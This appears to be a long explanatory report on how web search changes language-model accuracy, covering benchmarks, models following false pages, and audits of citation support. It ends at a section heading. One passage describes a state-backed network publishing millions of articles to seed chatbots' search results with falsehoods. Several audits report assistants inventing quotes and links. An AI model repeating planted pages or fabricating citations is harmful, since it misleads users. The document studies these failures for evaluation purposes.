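*GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post on the release of the next-generation model, reports an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for the thinking version and 5.8% with browsing. If the 10.9% covers only answers without browsing, search removed about 47% of the errors. If it also includes answers with browsing, the rate without browsing must have been higher, and search removed more than 47%.

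More recent figures mostly compare one model with its predecessor, so they cannot show how much search contributes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. According to Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026), the error rate on an internal OpenAI test fell from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 16.7% for GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October.

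### Two Google tests that cannot be subtracted

In Google's FACTS suite, the Parametric test is closed-book and the Search test gives models a web search tool. The table shows six models' results from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Parametric: correct | Parametric: abstained | Search: correct | Search: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% |
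| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5% | 3.8% | 64.6% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 22.5% |

GPT-5 mini scores 52 points higher on the test with search than on the one without, and Gemini 2.5 Pro less than one point higher. These gaps don't measure how much search adds, because the two tests have different questions and Cheng and colleagues made each set hard in a different way.

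The 2,104 Parametric questions each ask for one fact that appears in Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The team kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong without search. Many of the 1,884 Search questions require several facts. The team removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. For one part of the set, it also removed questions that Gemini could answer with an ordinary web search. For another part, people wrote questions that an earlier Gemini model got wrong even when it searched. The Search test therefore leaves out many of the easy questions that a search is most likely to answer, and its filters may put Gemini models at a disadvantage to their competitors.

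The paper makes one comparison with and without search on the same questions, using 932 that replace a name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for John Lennon. The Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. The gain was small because the models first had to work out whom each question was about, and older models did this less well.

The gain from retrieval looks much larger when the test uses questions that the model failed without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60% on the final Search test. Its score without search should be close to zero, because the team had removed the questions it could answer without searching.

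Models' rankings on Parametric and Search are safer to compare than their scores. GPT-4.1 answered more than three times as many Parametric questions correctly as GPT-5 mini, but GPT-5 mini did slightly better on Search. GPT-5 mini abstained on two-thirds of the Parametric questions, which are closed-book. On Search, it made 4.0 searches per question, compared with 3.2 for GPT-4.1. A model with a poor memory can thus outscore one with a good memory if it searches well. Search skill also improved faster than memory from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind reports that errors fell by 55% on Search and 35% on Parametric.

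### Rare facts and exact details

Retrieval helps most with facts that are easy to look up but hard to remember. The Parametric test includes questions about the boxer Cristian Mijares's record, which is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws, and the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical reagent. A model trained on a lot of text about boxing or chemistry may still get a digit wrong, but with the right page it only has to copy the answer.

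Which facts count as rare depends on the model. One of the small models that Singh and colleagues trained said someone was last on the Moon "200 years ago," but it answered 1972 when given passages about the Apollo program. Retrieval also corrected its date for the election of the first Australian prime minister from 1977 to 1901. A frontier model wouldn't need to search for either answer, but it may need to for the boxer's record.

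### Recent and private facts

The benchmarks above provide little evidence about recent events, because their designers excluded questions whose answers change. Cheng and colleagues restricted the closed-book test to stable facts and had three people check that each Search answer was unlikely to change within five years. This keeps the answer key valid, but it removes the questions for which a model's memory is certain to become outdated. Paired results on such benchmarks therefore understate the value of search to someone who wants to know today's train timetable or who won yesterday's election.

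*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on facts that change over time. Models of every size did badly on questions whose answers change quickly, and adding current search results to the prompt improved their answers substantially.

Private information is a similar case. If a company's sales records were never in the training data, closed-book accuracy on questions about them will be close to zero, and almost any working search will improve it. The experiments by Houliston and colleagues, in which small transformers learned to query unfamiliar databases, are a reasonable model of this situation.

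### Famous facts

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval helped the language models of the time answer questions about obscure subjects. It could also lower their accuracy on popular subjects, because the retrieved text sometimes misled a model that would otherwise have been right.

The harm appears smaller in recent models. The GPT-5 thinking models did at least as well with browsing as without it on all three of OpenAI's tests, including the one about general concepts. These models decide when to browse, and may not have searched on questions they could answer without it. For famous facts, searching now probably adds delay and expense more often than it causes wrong answers.

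### Counting and calculation

Retrieval does little for questions that are hard because of the steps needed to solve them. Singh and colleagues tested their 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and retrieval hardly changed the results, even when the search query included the correct answer. Most of these problems already contain every number the model needs, and the retrieved text was often a worksheet, a forum post or a product listing. Occasionally a passage supplied something useful, such as the number of pints in a gallon.

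A calculator or a short program is more useful than a search engine for such problems and for counting the letters in a word.

Some questions need both retrieval and arithmetic. One question in the FACTS Search test asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years. A search can find the years, but the model still has to add them, and a better search index won't prevent mistakes in the addition.

### Deciding when to search

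Mallen and colleagues used their finding to build a system that searched only when a subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, fell below a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each type of question, such as a person's birthplace or a film's director. On their set of about 14,000 questions, this gave better results than always searching or never searching. Larger models could skip many searches, while small ones needed to search almost every time.

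Because page views are only a crude guide to when a model should search, later systems used the question or the model's own output instead. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), Jiang, Xu and colleagues had a model draft its next sentence. If the model gave any token in the draft a low probability, it searched and rewrote the sentence using the retrieved passages. *Adaptive-RAG* (2024), by Jeong, Baek and colleagues, trained a small classifier to predict from the question whether the model should answer directly, search once or search in several steps.

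Today's assistants usually make this decision as part of their reasoning, with results as uneven as those that Pezzuti and colleagues logged.

A rule based on confidence works for rare facts if the model's confidence is accurate. It can fail for facts that change, because a model may be rightly confident about what was true when its training ended. Let $p$ be the probability that the remembered answer was correct at that time, $h$ the chance that the fact changes in any one year, and $t$ the number of years since. The chance that the remembered answer is still correct is about

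$$p\,(1-h)^t$$

Suppose a model is 98% sure who runs an organization, and a quarter of such posts change hands each year. After one year, the chance that its answer is still correct is 0.98 × 0.75, or 73.5%. This is just below the 75% threshold in the earlier example, where a wrong answer loses one point and a search earns half a point, so the model should search. After two years, the chance is 55%. For the capital of Australia, $h$ is close to zero, so the model can answer from memory.

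To apply this rule, a model needs the current date and estimates of when its training data end and how often a given kind of fact changes. It also has to identify when its answer depends on a fact that can change, which the agents in Pruthi's tests often failed to do.

Searching every time would avoid having to decide when to search, but it takes more computation. Singh and colleagues estimate that answering a million questions with retrieval adds computation equal to about 2.2% of that used to train their 3-billion-parameter model. At that rate, retrieval would use as much computation as training after about 45 million questions, which a popular assistant could receive within days.

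## What models do when a source contradicts their memory

Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of the US House Administration Committee in 1976. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked GPT-4o for the year without giving it a document, and it answered 1975. Given a page with the right date, it answered 1976. When they changed the date to 1965, the model answered 1965, but when they changed it to 2053, the model went back to 1975.

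No fixed rule handles all these cases. A system that always follows the retrieved page repeats the page's mistakes. In 2024, Google's search summaries included advice to put glue on pizza, presumably because the software had retrieved an erroneous or satirical page. But a system that always relied on its memory instead would get no benefit from retrieval. On the questions that Wu and colleagues used, GPT-4o answered 46.7% correctly from memory and 94.1% correctly when given a correct page.

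Suppose pages are right 90% of the time, and errors in pages and in memory are independent. If a model recalls an obscure kind of fact correctly 60% of the time, only the page is right on 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of questions and only the memory on 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%, so the model should follow the page when the two disagree. If it recalls a famous kind of fact correctly 99% of the time, only the page is right on 0.9% of questions and only the memory on 9.9%, so it should keep its own answer.

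### How often models follow a false page

In early experiments, models often ignored passages that contradicted their memory. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models still gave the answer they had memorized about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages written to contradict the models' answers, and the models changed their answers about 96% of the time. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) attributes the models' reliance on memory in the earlier experiments to crude substitutions. If someone changes only the director's name in a passage about a film, the other details still point to the original director.

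Wu and colleagues measured how often models accept a wrong answer from a page and how often they reject a right one. They collected nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a page containing the answer, and altered the pages by varying amounts. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o adopted the page's false answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the page was right, both models used its answer about 90% of the time, so Claude rejected more false answers than GPT-4o without also rejecting more correct ones.

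Models followed a false page less often if its answer was far from the truth, or if they had given their own answer a high probability. Adding four related documents also helped GPT-4o keep its correct answer 53.5% of the time instead of 35.5%, but it lowered Claude's use of correct pages from 90.1% to 77.8%.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested newer models on 450 questions, each paired with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In one condition, the sentence came before the question. In another, the model answered first, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was warned that the document might contain errors and told to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

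| Model | Sentence before question | After model's own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The first column is less alarming than it looks, because GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini could usually disregard the sentence when told to (last column). Without that instruction, they may have treated the sentence as a request to answer from it. They also could not answer many of the questions from memory. GPT-5.5 got only 62% right closed-book and Claude 52%, and a model without a good answer has little basis for rejecting a document.

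Once a model had committed to an answer, it was less likely to abandon it if the subject was famous. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 94.6% of questions about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 71.0% of those about the most-viewed. Models should switch less often on famous subjects, but 71.0% is still very high when the only support for the false answer is one sentence from an unnamed source.

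*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predict resistance better than fame does. This resistance can do harm, because a current page is most useful for facts that change. Jeripity Venkata found no similar effect using the number of edits to a subject's database entry, but the questions in that study were mostly about stable facts.

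Some researchers have looked for attention heads that favor either the model's memory or the source. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that later work found heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head is not a reliable fix. Two methods from 2026 instead compare the probabilities a model gives to different answers.

### TrustMargin: choosing between two finished answers

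Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, have a model answer each question twice, once closed-book and once with 20 retrieved passages. Their software then picks one of the two answers without any further training. It calculates

$$M = \bigl[\ell(y_R \mid q) - \ell(y_D \mid q)\bigr] + 0.5\,\bigl[\Delta(y_R) - \Delta(y_D)\bigr]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y_D$ the closed-book answer, $y_R$ the answer with passages, and $\ell$ the model's average log probability per token for an answer. The first bracket measures how plausible $y_R$ is from memory. In the second, $\Delta(y) = \ell(y \mid q, P) - \ell(y \mid P)$ is how much adding the question to the passages $P$ raises an answer's log probability. Subtracting $\ell(y \mid P)$ discounts a name that is likely only because it is prominent in the passages.

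The system chooses the retrieved answer if $M$ is above −1.5. The model produced $y_D$ from the question alone, so the first bracket is usually negative, which is why the threshold is negative too.

Suppose a model remembers 1975 and the passages give 1976. Given only the question, the model assigns log probabilities of −0.5 to 1975 and −2.0 to 1976, a difference of −1.5. If adding the question raises 1976 by 2.0 and 1975 by 0.5, the second part of $M$ is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. $M$ is then −1.5 + 0.75 = −0.75, so the system answers 1976. If the model had favored 1975 more strongly, giving 1976 a log probability of −4.0, $M$ would be −2.75 and the system would answer 1975.

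Xu and colleagues tested three Llama models on two sets of complex questions. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer 29.3% of the time closed-book, 28.8% with passages and 34.4% with TrustMargin. Always picking the better of the closed-book and passage answers would have scored about 40.4%, so TrustMargin achieved 46% of the possible gain over closed-book. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it achieved 26%.

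TrustMargin was better at accepting useful passages than at rejecting misleading ones. With the largest model, it chose the retrieved answer in 76% of the cases where that answer was better, but the closed-book answer in only 60% of the cases where that one was better. Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time. It also cannot help when both answers are wrong.

### Intent-guided decoding: correcting the answer token by token

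In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) intervene before the model finishes its answer. Their method, intent-guided decoding, compares the user's original prompt with two alternatives. In one, they tell the model to follow the most relevant excerpt from the page. In the other, they ask the question without the page, in three wordings.

The software first checks whether it can simply return the remembered answer. It does so if the closed-book versions largely agree, if they rate that answer at least three times as probable per token as the page's answer, and if the original prompt does not favor the page's answer. Otherwise it adjusts the probability of each token $v$ as the model writes:

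$$p_{\text{final}}(v) \propto p_{\text{user}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{page}}(v)}{p_{\text{memory}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

A positive $\lambda$ favors the document and a negative one favors memory. The sign of $\lambda$ depends on whether the user asked the model to follow the document or find the truth, and on which source gives the more confident prediction. When the two sources agree, $\lambda$ is close to zero.

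Suppose a page falsely names Sydney as Australia's capital. The original prompt gives "Sydney" a probability of 60% and "Canberra" 40%, the page prompt gives them 90% and 10%, and the memory prompt gives them 10% and 90%. A $\lambda$ of −0.5 then divides Sydney's probability under the original prompt by 3 and multiplies Canberra's by 3. After rescaling, "Canberra" has a probability of about 86%.

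Jin and colleagues tested five open-weight models on six sets of 500 questions, three with true pages and three with false ones. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy when they told it to give the true answer and warned it that the page might be misleading.

| Version | True pages | False pages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Full method | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| One closed-book prompt instead of three | 85.5% | 54.5% |
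| No token-by-token correction | 82.7% | 52.8% |
| No check for disagreement between sources | 77.5% | 70.5% |

Ordinary RAG did badly on false pages despite the warning, much as Llama and DeepSeek often ignored a similar instruction in Jeripity Venkata's test. The full method raised accuracy on false pages by almost 44 points but lowered it on true ones by 4.8 points. Using a single closed-book prompt recovered most of that loss but gave up 19 points of the gain on false pages. Strengthening the correction improved results on false pages but worsened them on true ones. Removing the check for disagreement made both results worse, so they do not always trade off against each other.

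With these figures, the method improves overall accuracy only if more than about 10% of pages are false. A company that searches its own well-kept manuals would probably lose accuracy by using the method, while a system that searches social media might gain some.

Both methods count a confident memory as evidence against the page, even when the fact has changed since the model's training. The false-page tests by Jin and colleagues always count the original answer as true, so they cannot measure how often the method would reject a correct update.

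### Chatbots and state-backed falsehoods

Some people plant false pages on the open web. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that Microsoft's Copilot cited one of a group of 13 fake news sites for a false claim about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president.

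An earlier NewsGuard audit suggested that web access had made chatbots more likely to repeat false news claims. The share of responses that did so rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero, as The Decoder reported. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the increase to both web access and the decline in refusals. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the share of responses repeating false claims rose from about 26% to 35%, so roughly half of the overall increase came from answering questions they would previously have declined.

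A test in July 2026 had more favorable results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false stories that had appeared since December 2025 and were spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to four search engines. They also examined the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo place above their results.

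An answer counted as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. The summaries debunked a majority of the claims overall, but Google's debunked most of them and Bing's less than half.

To compare chatbots and AI summaries with ordinary search, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge a story. A search failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. This method favors search engines because a single good link was enough to pass, even if most users would never open it.

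Bad sources may still have affected the answers. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded, though a lack of reliable coverage could explain both the citations and the failures. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The small sample of 30 questions about 15 stories also provides little basis for ranking individual chatbots.

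### Full Fact's 39 errors

In August 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a much less favorable analysis. Since February, its staff had been asking AI models neutrally worded questions about claims the charity was checking, just before publishing each article and again afterward. They used three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT through APIs. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. For example, several models described an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real.

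Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from its count. NPR's test produced 180 chatbot answers, and if a quarter of them were not clear debunks, about 45 were unsatisfactory. The two investigations therefore found similar numbers of problems, but NPR reported them as a share of all answers, while Full Fact listed the mistakes.

The questions also differed. Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 concerned an image or video, which is harder to check by searching for text. Many of NPR's stories had been circulating for weeks or months, while Full Fact asked its first questions before it had published its own correction. Once the articles appeared, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected its answer, but two Gemini models still described a fake photograph of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real.

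OpenAI objected that Full Fact had not tested the ordinary ChatGPT product and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google pointed out that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that when it repeated the test on its website, the website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, so the result does not show how the website would have answered before the fact checks existed.

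### Separating bad sources from bad judgment

With retrieval, a model's accuracy depends on both the quality of its sources and how well it judges them. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it receives mainly reliable pages and 50% of the time otherwise. If the share of questions with mainly reliable pages rises from 30% to 90% as fact-checkers publish their articles, the model's accuracy rises from 63.5% to 90.5%. A model with better judgment, right 80% of the time even without mainly reliable pages, would go from 84.5% to 93.5%. Readers therefore can't tell from a single score whether a chatbot did better because of its judgment or its sources.

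A test could separate a model's judgment from the quality of the pages it finds by giving several models the same sets of saved pages about recent claims. Researchers would vary the proportion of reliable pages in each set from none to all. Differences between models reading the same pages would reflect their judgment, while changes in one model's accuracy across sets would show how much it depends on its sources. Letting each model run its own searches would then show how much its choice of pages raises or lowers its accuracy. Some pages should correctly contradict an outdated memory, because otherwise a model could score well by rejecting everything it reads. Full Fact's before-and-after questions would suit this design if its staff saved the pages each model retrieved on both dates.

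## How often cited sources support the answers

An assistant can give the right answer and still cite a page that doesn't contain it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) proposed two measures of citation quality. Citation recall is the share of an answer's factual sentences whose citations fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany.

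### Scoring an invented answer

Suppose an assistant writes five sentences about the town library and cites five pages, A to E.

| Sentence | Citations | What the pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Lund runs the library. | A | A names Lund as head and lists the opening hours | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| She studied history and speaks Danish. | B, C | B mentions her degree, C her Danish | Yes | 2 of 2 |
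| The library lent 90,000 books last year. | D | D gives 80,000 | No | 0 of 1 |
| It opens at nine on weekdays. | None | | No | None |
| The building dates from 1911. | A, E | E gives the year, A does not | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%. Pages B and C each support only half of one sentence, but both citations count because together they support all of it. The sentence about opening hours is true, but it lowers recall because it cites no page.

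Recall and precision are each easy to raise alone. A system would have high recall but very low precision if it cited every page on the web for every sentence, and it could have perfect precision if it cited a source for only one obvious fact.

The same answer gets different scores under other rules. If researchers ignore sentences without citations, three of the remaining four pass, or 75%. If they accept support from any page the answer cites, the opening hours pass too, because page A lists them, and the score is 80%. If every sentence has to pass, the whole answer fails.

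### References from memory and links from a search

A model without search writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by predicting likely tokens. It may combine a real author, a plausible title and a suitable journal into an article that doesn't exist. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics and checked the 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented. In the same year a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up.

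Retrieval largely replaces invented sources with real pages that may not contain the claim. A link that software copies from the search results leads to a page that exists, but a model that can search may still write a web address itself. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced credible-looking links to pages that did not exist. Some pointed to the broadcasters' own sites, and Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had removed articles without explanation.

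Software can detect a dead link, but a person or another model has to read the page to find out whether a working link supports a claim.

### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are search summaries that a Gemini model writes, usually with links. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and received overviews for 96.4% of them. They used HallOumi, a small model trained to compare statements with documents, to check each statement that had citations against the cited pages. HallOumi could check 12,175 statements and judged 47.1% of them to be supported. In one overview, the advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head appeared in none of the cited pages.

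HallOumi was too strict. In a sample of 100 statements, people judged 67 to be supported, and HallOumi recognized 51 of those, or 76.1%. It also wrongly accepted 3 of the other 33, or 9.1%. If $s$ is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should therefore report

$$0.761\,s + 0.091\,(1-s) = 0.471$$

which gives $s = 0.567$. The corrected estimate is thus 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45–69% because the sample was small.

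This figure leaves out 4,996 factual statements that had no citation and 2,618 that HallOumi could not classify as supported or unsupported because at least one cited page was unreadable. If the uncited statements count as unsupported, as they would for citation recall, the corrected share drops to about 40%.

Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found almost no correlation (0.01) between those scores and the share of supported statements. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as those with citations. Gemini may have answered mainly from its weights, or found pages to cite after composing the answer. The researchers say that comparing Gemini's advice with and without retrieval could help separate these explanations.

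A larger audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), found far fewer problems. It collected 7,583 overviews from 55,393 trending searches run between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited. It found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%, and for another 1.4% the pages disagreed with one another. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while its sources described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

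The unsupported share of 11.0% may be too high. The researchers could not read pages on social media and video sites, and about 60% of the missing or contradicted claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. Some weather forecasts were also wrongly counted as unsupported, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

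Even so, only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim. The average overview made about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 89% chance of support, just 22% of overviews would have been fully supported, so the unsupported claims must cluster in some overviews.

The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times* with two generations of Gemini. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy over 4,326 searches rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages could not confirm also rose, from 37% to 56%, so the share of all answers that were both correct and confirmed fell from about 54% to 40%.

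Google said that the study had "serious holes". Search Engine Land reports that the questions came from SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues found errors in that benchmark's answer key, which could affect the accuracy figures but would not easily explain the fall in support. A newer model that recalls more facts may instead answer more of these questions from its weights and cite pages that only cover the general subject.

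### Why one product scored both 57% and 89%

The gap between the two academic audits is too large for a change in Google's product alone to explain. Subject alone doesn't explain it either, since Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims about health, though from only 74 overviews.

Trending searches are mostly short and often concern sports or entertainment, while half of the medical questions had more than 31 words, and some were conversations with several turns. Support fell as the medical questions became more complex, from 52.2% for the simplest group to 46.3% for the most complex. This drop is too small to explain the whole gap.

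The scoring rules differed as well. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page an overview cited, as did the rule that gave the library answer 80%, while Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages attached to each statement. A single claim is also easier to support than a longer statement, which fails if any part lacks support. Grok also counted a claim as supported when a page backed it only in broader terms, which applied to 4.4% of claims.

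Running both graders and both rules on one set of overviews would show how much each difference matters. Both teams have released their data, so other researchers could do this without new searches.

### Chatbots and the news

Staff at the charity Full Fact asked several leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and compared the replies with answers they had written themselves. The results appear in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the charity's AI Trust Benchmark. One of the five criteria, transparency, included citing good sources. Many answers were accurate, but the models attributed claims to sources inconsistently. Some also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A page about England may not support such an answer for a reader in Glasgow.

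The EBU and BBC study had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants answered 30 common questions about the news in May and June 2025. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. These problems included claims missing from the cited page, answers with no sources and unverifiable attributions. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

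Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant errors in the quotes. In an answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity altered a union leader's words and apparently invented two other quotes.

Some citations were unrelated to the question. Perplexity's sources for an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico included a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak. The test may have encouraged this, because each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. An assistant that found little relevant material there might have cited unrelated articles.

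In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of an excerpt. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article among its first three results.

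The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 links led to error pages. The tools rarely declined to answer, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. The test asked the tools to identify the source of a passage, not to answer a question with evidence, so these figures don't measure how often claims are unsupported. They mainly show how inaccurate references can be when a tool writes them without finding the page.

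Liu and colleagues ran the earliest of these audits, sending 1,450 queries each to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. Human graders found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall) and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). Answers with more precise citations tended to seem less useful. The researchers suspect this is because some engines copied sentences closely from web pages, which makes a citation accurate even when the sentence doesn't help answer the question.

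### Legal and medical tools

Commercial legal research tools can search collections of genuine cases and statutes, so their links should rarely lead to invented ones. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three such tools with just over 200 legal questions for their study *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

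Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did on 33%. The tools hallucinated 23–60% less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, which hallucinated on 43%, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval because the products may have used different models and instructions. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, which left it fewer chances to be wrong.

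Some of the remaining errors involved real cases. For example, Lexis+ AI described a standard for abortion restrictions from a 1992 Supreme Court decision as current law, although the court had overruled that decision in 2022. Checking that the case exists would not have caught this mistake.

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that measures how well models cite medical sources. SourceCheckup splits answers into statements and uses a language model to compare them with the cited pages. Doctors checked a sample of the language model's judgments. The researchers tested seven models on 800 questions.

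Between 50% and 90% of the answers, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. GPT-4o with web search was at the better end of this range. Nearly half of its answers contained such a statement, but only about 30% of its individual statements lacked full support. A news report could therefore correctly give its failure rate as "half" or "a third", depending on whether it counted answers or statements.

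### Reading the figures together

The table lists what passed in five of the audits.

| Answers collected | System and questions | Grader | What had to pass | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | AI Overviews, medical questions | HallOumi, corrected | Each cited statement, against its own pages | 57% |
| March–April 2026 | AI Overviews, trending searches | Grok 4.1 Fast | Each claim, against all cited pages | 89% |
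| February 2026 | AI Overviews, SimpleQA questions | HallOumi | Each correct answer as a whole | 44% |
| May–June 2025 | Four assistants, news questions | Journalists | Each answer, for significant sourcing problems | 69% |
| February–March 2023 | Four search engines, varied questions | Trained annotators | Each factual sentence, against its own citations | 51.5% |

These numbers do not form a trend because the tests used different standards. The 2023 engines appear to do better than Gemini 3 did in February 2026, but in Oumi's test a whole answer failed if the links did not confirm every part of it. The journalists in 2025 could overlook a minor fault that would have failed a sentence in 2023.

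Two of the audits compared older and newer versions of the same products, and their results differed. Oumi found less support after Google moved to Gemini 3. The BBC found that the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in its own December 2024 test to 37% by mid-2025. The share with significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The BBC used some paid versions the first time and only free ones the second, so its comparison is also approximate.

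Most of the other results describe products that no longer exist in the same form. NeevaAI closed in 2023, and Microsoft renamed Bing Chat as Copilot. The journalists judged ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini running on 2.5 Flash, both several generations old by December 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still quotes the 2025 results, alongside a survey in which 10% of people used chatbots for news, up from about 7% a year earlier. Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the coming year, which could show whether attribution improves as companies replace their models.

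## Whether checking answers against sources makes them more trustworthy

An audit finds unsupported claims after users have read them. Software can run the same kind of check before users see an answer, then delete or correct the claims that fail. How much this helps depends on the evidence the checker finds and on what readers do with the result.

### How a checker works

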